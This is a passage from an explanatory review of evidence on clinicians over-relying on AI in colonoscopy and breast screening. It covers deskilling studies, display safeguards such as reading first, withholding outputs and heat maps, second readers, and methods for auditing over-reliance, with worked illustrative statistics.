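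van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This could benefit patients overall, but the Polish study did not measure how well the endoscopists exposed the bowel wall.

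Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials to determine whether the effect is real. They also repeated their concern that existing trials comparing AI days with AI-free days will exaggerate the benefit of AI if exposure to it lowers detection on AI-free days. In the Polish centres, such a comparison would suggest that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Zhou considers this exaggeration hard to establish for the earlier trials without checking whether the endoscopists in each control group had used AI.

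### Studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

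| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was in use, but after it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group's remaining gain almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which endoscopist performed each examination (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The three endoscopists with the lowest initial rates performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

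The result for the experienced group is more relevant to the Polish study. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI while it was on. If they had largely ignored it, they would have had little reason to lose skill. In the inexperienced group, ordinary learning over the years of the trial could have hidden some harm.

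Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori from the Polish team, offer another explanation for the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore fade once clinicians no longer expect help.

A Japanese study fits that explanation less well, because its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues reported on a hospital that installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. In the examinations without AI, endoscopists with an initial detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, while those with a lower initial rate showed no significant change.

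Endoscopists could have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison group that never used it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings reassuring but points out that they come from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the same data found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the boxes the AI draws may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers give the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it. They argue that, because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, differences between the patients are a likelier explanation than missed tumours. An endoscopist would indeed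 seldom overlook a growth of that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. Even if the AI did distract endoscopists, that would be a momentary effect rather than deskilling.

### Do trainees learn from AI or depend on it?

Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials in which trainees or less experienced endoscopists performed 3,158 colonoscopies. AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about seven percentage points. None of the trials tested the endoscopists without AI afterwards, so the improvement could reflect learning, temporary help or growing dependence.

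In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists at one Polish centre, three who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. They examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flatter and easier to miss.

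Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking frequent alerts, including false ones, may have taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained group took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, which fits this idea, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations.

The 6,000 examinations make the result look more certain than it is, because only six people performed them. Endoscopists differ greatly in how many adenomas they find, and the paper cites earlier research in which trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36%. Suppose that individual rates have a standard deviation of six points. The difference between the averages of two groups of three people would then have a standard deviation of:

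6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4.9 points

The observed gap of about five points could easily arise even if AI training had no effect. The two groups may also have had different mentors.

Radiology trainees may respond differently, since reading a mammogram involves no camera technique and the AI can mark the whole image at once. The ten trainees in the experiment by Cîrlig and colleagues read without AI before using it but not afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether they had learned anything lasting.

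### Why a loss of skill would matter

A human reviewer protects patients from the AI's mistakes only if the reviewer can recognise them unaided. Suppose that 60 of the women screened have cancer and the AI marks 48 of the cancers. The readers accept all the correct marks and find half of the other 12 themselves, for a total of 54. If their unaided detection fell by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the Polish study, they would find about 5 of those 12, for a total of about 53.

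| | Cancers found before the decline | Cancers found after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI working | 54 | About 53 |
| AI unavailable | 45 | 36 |

The programme detects about one fewer cancer while the AI works, too small a loss for anyone to notice, but nine fewer if the software fails. A good detection rate with AI is therefore no evidence that the service could manage without it. These figures are invented, and a fall in the adenoma detection rate does not translate directly into missed breast cancers, but the loss would still be larger without the AI wherever the AI finds most of the disease.

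Services sometimes stop using AI. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried a system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, so the unit did not keep it. A hospital might also lose access to its AI because of a technical fault, or suspend it after an update made it less accurate.

Clinicians do not need to keep every skill that AI takes over. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and argue that handing tasks to automation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent or misleading. In screening, those abilities include finding disease without a prompt, which clinicians practise less when software directs their attention.

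### Can regular work without AI preserve skill?

The most common proposal is scheduled practice with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this during routine work or in simulations, and they want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Two other gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, recommend AI-free sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence and teaching on the flat growths that are easiest to miss.

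Neither letter reports a test of these measures, but the Polish and Japanese studies provide some indirect evidence. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their endoscopists still performed almost half of the examinations in the analysis without it. If the fall in detection was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. In Japan, where half of the rooms had AI, unaided detection held steady. Switching the AI off for part of the week may therefore not be enough.

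Practice with feedback might work better, because clinicians would learn what they had missed. A radiology department could have its readers judge past mammograms with known outcomes, without AI, and then show them any cancers they overlooked.

To test the effect on trainees, Altal and colleagues propose randomly assigning them to different amounts of AI use during training, then comparing their performance during a planned period without it. For trained clinicians, Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works both with and without AI. Such trials would need an AI-free period long enough to distinguish a lapse in attention, which might pass within days, from a loss of skill that requires relearning.

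## Which changes in display and reading order reduce over-reliance?

Practice without AI may help clinicians keep their skills, but it does not stop them from following a wrong output when the AI is on. Hospitals and software makers can also change what clinicians see and when they see it. Most proposed changes are meant to make clinicians judge the image themselves or to help them recognise a doubtful output.

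Many tests of these ideas used lay volunteers, who may behave differently from clinicians. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies reporting automation bias recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing a task from their own work showed much weaker bias in three studies and none in four others. Expertise does not always prevent bias, however, since experiments by Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues found clear effects among clinicians reading mammograms.

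### Judging the image before seeing the AI

If a clinician records a judgement before the AI's output appears, the output cannot anchor that judgement. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs, a task close to their everyday work. Eleven saw the image and the AI's output together. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it.

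When the AI flagged an abnormality, radiologists who saw the AI's result together with the scan reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's result. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were not life-threatening (76% against 65%) and almost disappeared for critical ones (67% against 65%). The table gives the radiologists' accuracy on the abnormalities that experts were expected to disagree about least.

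| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image and AI together | 96% | 62% |
| Own judgement first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have helped a little when the AI was wrong and cost a little when it was right. If these figures are exact and *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, showing everything together gives higher overall accuracy when:

2*a* > 4(1 − *a*), or *a* > 2/3

Most screening software is right far more often than that. But this calculation weights all errors equally, and a missed cancer may matter more in a screening programme than a needless recall. The four-point gain is also small enough to be due to chance, and most of it came from fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses.

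The radiologists who judged first resisted the AI's errors partly by disregarding nearly all its advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. In a screening programme, a reader this reluctant to reconsider would also dismiss correct warnings. However, German radiologists accepted more than 1,000 safety-net alerts that appeared after they had cleared an image, so judging first need not make readers this reluctant.

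Judging first did not slow the veterinary radiologists, who spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image in either arrangement. Other studies found that it did take longer. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that radiologists checked chest CT scans faster when older detection software displayed its marks during the reading instead of afterwards, with slightly poorer performance.

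*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a language model, giving their own opinion either before or after seeing the model's. Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. Going first took them about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Because the model's advice was generally good, the trial is better evidence of the drawbacks of judging first than of whether it protects doctors from the model's errors.

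The model in the trial also had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A clinic that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the model and the model's answer from the doctor.

Clinicians can still change a judgement after recording it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who had already made a correct diagnosis occasionally abandoned it for the AI's wrong one. The worklist can also influence a reader before she opens an image. Eisemann and colleagues report that the German software has a tab that shows only examinations tagged "normal", one after another, for fast reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with an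 unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously change how readily radiologists flag an image. A list of supposedly normal images could shift this in the opposite direction.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

In selective prediction, the AI gives no output when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually test this by simulation, assuming that clinicians will then decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

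The clinicians normally treated patients with acute respiratory failure, but in this study they chose treatments for written cases in an online survey. The 45 cases came from real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a combination of these or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. A working AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

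Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's scores and 134 to see only some of them. For the second group, they used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total, because a real system would sometimes withhold correct predictions too. These clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score, and had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

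The results below cover only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction for withholding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of accuracy lost to wrong advice. All of that gain came from fewer unnecessary treatments. Clinicians left real disease untreated as often when the AI gave no prediction as when it gave a wrong one, and significantly more often than when they worked without AI.

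Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing AI score as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the scores they could see may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could also have affected both comparisons with the baseline.

Experience with AI may help. When the AI withheld its prediction, clinicians who had used decision support software before failed to treat real disease 2 percentage points more often than at baseline, compared with 13 points for those who had not. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

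In breast screening, the AI could withhold its whole result rather than one score among several. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. But mammography software that marks suspicious areas already displays nothing when it finds none, so a programme using selective prediction would have to make a withheld result look clearly different from a finding of nothing suspicious.

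Real software also has no access to the true diagnosis. It has to rely on signs of its own uncertainty, so it would still display a "normal" result for a cancer it had missed with high confidence.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cancers, and so less false reassurance, but more false alarms.

The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues shows how strongly a threshold can affect clinicians. Their AI flagged an abnormality if its score was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the image and the AI's output together reported 20% of the abnormalities with scores just below the threshold (55–59%) and 48% of those just above it (60–65%). They could see that the scores hardly differed, so the flag probably caused most of the increase. Among radiologists who judged the image before seeing the AI's output, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

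Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. A reader finds 90% of the cancers the AI marks and, like the readers in Taib's experiment, 39% of those it does not.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI marks | 48 | 54 |
| Healthy women with a mark | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cancers the reader finds | About 48 | About 51 |

With the lower threshold, the reader finds three more cancers but has to examine marks on another 500 healthy women. If the extra false alarms led her to accept only 84% of the correct marks instead of 90%, the gain would disappear. These figures are invented apart from the 39%, but a programme could use its own to estimate how far acceptance of correct marks could fall before it lost the gain.

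### Showing confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help the clinician judge when to rely on the AI and when to doubt it. This works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If the AI gives a cancer a very low suspicion score with high confidence, the confidence score won't help the clinician catch the error.

Clinicians also need to know what the number means. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images with a score of 80% really show the disease. Calibration depends on prevalence. Suppose that a developer calibrated an AI on images of which half showed cancer. A score of 80% then means odds of four to one. If only 0.6% of the women screened have cancer, the odds become:

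4 × (0.006 ÷ 0.994) ≈ 0.024

The true probability is therefore about 2.4%, not 80%. A reader who does not know this will be far too alarmed by a high score.

Clinicians do not always use a displayed score sensibly. The veterinary radiologists had exact scores but still responded mainly to the flag. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but uncertain AI outputs worsened performance.

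Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases in which it is confident, and that clinicians read the rest and see its output only when they are unsure. Clinicians would then not see the most harmful outputs. In screening, however, no clinician would read the cases that the AI most confidently misses.

### Explanations and heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. A radiologist who sees that the AI responded to a skin fold can in principle reject its conclusion, but such explanations can also make a wrong conclusion more persuasive.

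Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, ran two experiments in which 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a real AI, but the researchers had chosen all 30 and made eight of them wrong. In the first experiment, one group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heat map, and a third could open both the heat map and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass.

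Across both experiments, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference to their errors, even though the radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases that had one. They rarely spent more than two seconds on the charts. Most of the radiologists read few mammograms and had never used AI, so high-volume screening readers might respond differently.

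Studies of skin cancer diagnosis have found mixed effects of AI explanations on average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, average accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI but no explanations to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with them.

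Even when explanations improve average results, they may not help clinicians reject wrong outputs. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the AI's output in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

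Jabbour's team found something similar in an earlier randomised study. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Heat maps may also be too unreliable to serve as a warning. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heat maps almost half the time.

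Drawing a plain box around the suspicious area may reduce over-reliance. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, three of them with simulated AI results. For the four lung cancers that the simulated AI labelled normal, the radiologists' miss rate was 2.7% without AI, 33.0% with AI and 20.7% with an AI that also drew boxes.

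The boxes appeared only on images the AI called abnormal, so they cannot have pointed to these four cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the images that had them, leaving more attention for the rest. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain the improvement. The analysis also covered only five radiologists, who together made 20 readings of these cancers per session, so the difference amounts to two or three readings.

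### Training and practice on AI failures

Simply telling clinicians that an AI can fail seems to do little to help them notice its mistakes, though knowing how it fails should help. In the second experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists watched a video about AI's pitfalls, its potential or both, or watched no video. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

Longer or more specific training has not clearly solved the problem either. Wrong advice from ChatGPT misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had completed 20 hours of training. Sossavi and colleagues report that the second readers in the French double-reading experiment had a 30-minute session with ten practice cases and a page on the AI's common failures. They still overlooked 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader, human or AI, had missed. Neither study included an untrained group, so the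 training may have helped somewhat.

More intensive practice might do better. Liu and colleagues suggest giving medical students AI-generated diagnoses that include plausible but physiologically inconsistent options, so that they have to find the flaws. They also recommend DEFT-AI, a form of supervision in which trainees state their reasoning before they see the AI's advice. A screening programme could similarly have its readers practise on images its AI got wrong.

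A course that shows readers images the AI misjudged takes them away from their work, and its lessons may go out of date when the software changes. It could also teach them to distrust the AI too much, because seeing only failures makes failure look common. Mixing in many images that the AI judged correctly would reduce this risk.

### Requiring a reason

Clinicians may think more carefully about an output if they have to write down why they accept or reject it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends recording when a pathologist overrides the AI.

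The effect of requiring a reason is likely to depend on which choice takes more work. If only disagreement with the AI requires a reason, agreeing becomes easier, and the rule could increase automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A busy radiologist might respond in the same way, although the task was not clinical.

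Keeping a record of the AI's result may also discourage radiologists from disagreeing with it. Two of the sessions run by Bernstein and colleagues differed only in whether the radiologists believed that the result would stay in the patient's file. They followed 86.0% of the AI's false alarms when they believed it would, compared with 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. The difference is about two readings out of 40, and no real patient's record was involved.

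Requiring a reason for agreement as well would remove the imbalance, but it would add work. If each reason took ten seconds, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would spend about 14 hours a year writing them, nearly all for healthy women, and she might soon enter the same phrase every time. A programme could limit the work by asking for reasons only when the reader and the AI initially disagree, whether she then keeps her own reading or accepts the AI's.

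Cîrlig and colleagues asked trainees why they had revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. Trainees who changed a rating were about as likely to say that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

Some designs slow clinicians down without asking for a written reason. Fogliato and colleagues describe experiments in which lay participants who had to request the AI's advice, or wait for it to load, relied on it less and performed better, but took longer. Of the two studies in which Ud Din and colleagues found a safety benefit, one deliberately added friction to the clinician's work with the AI, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

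### Adding a second reader

If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers (0.2 × 0.2) are missed by both. But if both readers see the same AI output, they may both miss the same cancers as the AI.

Suppose that the AI misses a share *m* of cancers. Each reader misses a share *f* of those cancers and a share *g* of the rest, and the readers' misses are otherwise unrelated. The share of cancers that both miss is:

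*mf*² + (1 − *m*)*g*²

The AI in the table misses 15% of cancers. Readers who partly rely on it miss 60% of the cancers it misses and 10% of those it detects.

| How the readers use the AI | Each reader misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both ignore it | 20% | 4% |
| Both partly rely on it | 17.5% | 6.3% |
| Both always follow it | 15% | 15% |
| One always follows it, the other never sees it | 15% and 20% | 3% |

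Two readers can perform worse as a pair with the AI, even though it improves each reader individually. If both always follow it, the second reader adds nothing, and the pair misses exactly what the AI misses. An experiment that tests readers one at a time would measure the improvement but not this loss.

Hiding the AI's output from one of the two readers restores an independent check without requiring more readings. That reader loses the AI's help, but her colleague still has it. She also can't be shown her colleague's marks, because they could pass on the AI's influence. Telling readers whether an opinion came from a person or an AI seems to have made them more critical in the French experiment, but it does not make their judgement independent.

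### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

The table ranks the safeguards for an individual reader by the strength of the evidence that they reduce the harm from wrong outputs.

| Safeguard | Most relevant test | Clinicians doing their own kind of work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Withholding doubtful outputs | 259 hospital clinicians | Yes, with written cases | Fewer false alarms, but no fewer misses |
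| 2. Judging before seeing the AI | 19 veterinary radiologists | Yes, with X-rays of dogs | Slightly less agreement with the AI, right or wrong |
| 3. Added friction or contrasting explanations | Two studies in a review | Yes | Some benefit |
| 4. Boxes around suspicious areas | Five radiologists | Yes, with simulated AI | Fewer misses, perhaps because of practice |
| 5. Changing the threshold | The veterinary experiment | Yes, but only one threshold | Flags strongly affect decisions |
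| 6. Confidence scores | 227 radiologists | Yes | Uncertain outputs did harm |
| 7. Practice on known AI failures | The French experiment | Yes, but with no untrained group | Benefit unknown |
| 8. Requiring a reason | 2,784 people doing annotation | No | Extra effort reduced corrections |
| 9. Heat maps and short videos | 92 radiologists | Yes, with simulated AI | No significant benefit |

Heat maps and videos rank last because researchers tested them directly and found no significant benefit, whereas the safeguards just above them have hardly been tested. Neither of the two top-ranked safeguards clearly reduced missed disease, which is the greater danger in most screening arrangements. Hiding the AI's output from one of two readers has the clearest rationale for reducing missed disease, because that reader reaches a judgement without the AI's influence.

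Experts most readily recommend confidence scores, practice on known failures and required reasons, but these measures have the least evidence behind them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* says that calibrated probabilities and an independent first reading are as critical to reliability as the algorithm's performance. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, which covers breast imaging, acknowledges that direct evidence is still limited on many of the biases these measures are meant to counter.

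## How can a screening programme audit for over-reliance?

A programme that hides the AI's output from one reader, or changes how it displays "normal" tags, needs to check whether the change has worked. Routine statistics are a poor way to check, because the recall rate, the cancer detection rate and the positive predictive value can all look good while readers overlook cancers that the AI has missed.

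### Why ordinary quality measures can miss it

Suppose the AI gives a low score to a mammogram with a faint tumour, and a reader who would otherwise have flagged the image clears it. Because the reader and the AI agree, the case does not go to arbitration and the programme does not recall the woman. Her record looks like a healthy woman's until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screen.

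Interval cancers eventually reveal some of these misses, but they are so rare that even a large increase is hard to distinguish from chance. The standard arm of the MASAI trial had 1.76 per 1,000 women. Suppose that a programme wants to be able to detect a 20% rise, to 2.112 per 1,000, by comparing women screened with AI with a similar group screened without it. Researchers usually require 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real) and a 5% significance level (a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none). The number of women needed in each group is approximately:

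*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.00176, *p*₂ is 0.002112, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The formula gives about 245,000 women in each group.

| Rise in interval cancers | Women needed in each group | Interval cancers expected without and with the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 935,000 | 1,646 and 1,810 |
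| 20% | 245,000 | 431 and 517 |
| 50% | 44,500 | 78 and 117 |

A programme that screens 50,000 women a year with AI would take almost five years to reach 245,000. It would then have to wait another two or three years, until the last of these women were due for their next screen.

A 20% rise means 3.5 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. In the earlier example based on Taib's experiment, readers who deferred to the AI missed about four extra cancers per 10,000, so even deference that strong could take years to show up in the interval cancer rate. It might never show up there if the AI also helped readers find other cancers, or if some of the missed cancers were found only at the next screen.

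Programmes already review old mammograms of women who later turn out to have cancer, as European guidelines recommend. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that up to half of cancers show something on an earlier image, from minor, benign-looking features to obvious tumours. A programme could check for over-reliance by adding the AI's score and each reader's original judgement to these reviews. If the AI gave a plainly visible tumour a low score and no reader flagged it, over-reliance is a possible cause, although the readers might also have missed it without AI.

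### Signals that arrive sooner

Several other measures can give an earlier warning, but each can mislead.

| Measure | Possible sign of over-reliance | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, split by whether the AI was right | Readers often agree with wrong outputs | Most shared misses are unknown at first |
| Decisions changed after seeing the AI's output | Readers often abandon correct decisions | Nothing changes if the reader and the AI both overlook a cancer |
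| Reading time on images tagged "normal" | Times keep falling | Easy images need less time |
| Blinded re-reading of a random sample of "normal" images | New readers flag images that the first readers cleared | Few samples contain a missed cancer |
| Known cancers inserted into routine work | Readers miss more of them when they see a "normal" tag | The chosen cancers may differ from the AI's usual misses |
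| Performance without AI | Readers find less disease than they used to | This measures deskilling, and people may try harder in a test |

A reader's overall rate of agreement with the AI is almost useless for detecting over-reliance. Suppose the AI misses 12 cancers among 10,000 women. One reader finds eight of the 12 and another finds only two. If the two readers make the same decision about every other woman, their rates of agreement with the AI differ by 0.06 percentage points.

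The agreement rate is more informative when split by whether the AI was right. According to counts published by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers in the French double-reading experiment agreed with 95% of correct first readings and 52% of wrong ones, including 62% of missed cancers. These figures cover both human and AI first readers.

The researchers could calculate those rates because they knew every diagnosis. A live programme soon learns about the AI's false alarms, but in the first months it knows that the AI missed a cancer only if a reader caught it. Early figures therefore overstate readers' independence from the AI.

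Double reading offers a partial solution if only one of the two readers sees the AI's output. The programme can then compare the two readers on cancers that the AI missed but at least one reader flagged. Suppose that the reader without AI flagged 15 cancers that the other reader missed, and the reader with AI flagged five that the other missed. If the AI's output made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The programme would have to assign the two roles at random, so that the better readers did not all work without AI. It might also have to pool results from many centres, since German radiologists found only 20 cancers among nearly 155,000 examinations tagged "normal".

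*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for assessing lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Auditors can then count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to an incorrect one, and how often they corrected a mistake. They should divide the number of harmful changes by the number of cases in which the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Dividing by all cases would make deference look rare even if clinicians often deferred to the AI when it was wrong. This measure can still miss over-reliance if clinicians take less care over their initial decision because they expect the AI to check it.

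Reading times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the German study, Eisemann and colleagues found a median of 16 seconds for images tagged "normal" but a mean of 39, which suggests that a minority of very long readings, perhaps with interruptions, raised the mean. Medians are therefore more useful for an audit. The study lacked a comparison without AI. A programme could get one by recording reading times before it introduces AI, then running the software on the same images to find out which it would have tagged. A later fall in reading time on similar images would show that readers had sped up, but not that they had missed anything.

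Re-reading images that the AI has cleared is a more direct check. It is one of the few options if no clinician normally sees those images, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests it in that situation. But if over-reliance caused readers to miss one cancer in every 10,000 images tagged "normal", a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one. The audit would mostly measure how often the two sets of readers disagreed about healthy women. Choosing images with scores just below the threshold might find more cancers, but the result would no longer represent all "normal" images. The new readers should not know which images the AI cleared, so the sample also needs some that it flagged.

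### Inserting known cancers

Evans and colleagues slipped old mammograms into a hospital's routine work and suggested using the method for audits. They gave each case a fictitious name, identity number and medical history, and kept the results out of the official records. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. None said they had recognised a test case.

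To audit for over-reliance, a programme would choose cancers that its AI missed but that people can see, then show the AI's "normal" tag on a random half and hide it on the rest. Readers in Taib's experiment missed 29% of such cancers without AI and 61% with it. To detect a difference that large with 80% power, a programme would need only about 35 inserted cancers in each half. To detect a rise from 29% to 39%, it would need about 350. These figures assume independent readings, so a programme with few readers or few different cases would need more.

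Inserting test cases requires far fewer cases than waiting for interval cancers, because every inserted case tests the situation that matters. However, each one takes up a reader's time, and somebody has to prepare it and keep it out of real patients' records. Readers who know about the tests may also become more careful, which would be good for patients, but they might become less careful again when the audit stopped.

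A separate test session is easier to organise but less realistic. All six of Evans's radiologists who took part in the laboratory session found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. A good result in such a session shows that readers can recognise the cancers, which helps detect deskilling, but it does not show that they would notice them in a long list of healthy women.

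### What a programme needs to record

The most important item is the reader's judgement before she sees the AI's output. If the records contain only her final decision and it matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether she agreed independently or deferred. The software should save her first judgement with the time and prevent her from editing it later. An audit also needs:

- the AI's score, marks, software version and threshold
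- what the reader could see on the screen, including tags in the worklist, and when it appeared
- the final decision, the reading time and any arbitration
- the diagnosis, including interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen.

The AI's result is often ready long before anyone reads the image, so the software has to hide the result until the reader has recorded an opinion. In the live part of Google's NHS study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI typically finished about 18 minutes after the mammogram, and the first human reading came about two days later.

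Old record systems may make auditing difficult. Eight of the nine British screening services the researchers interviewed still relied on paper to organise reading, and the national screening software could not record AI results automatically. A paper form might show a reader's decision but would be poor evidence of whether she had already seen the AI's result.

When readers see the AI's result from the start, as in the triage arm of the EDITH trial, there is no earlier judgement to record. A programme could instead hide the result for a small random share of examinations and compare how often readers flag images with equally low scores when they can and cannot see the score.

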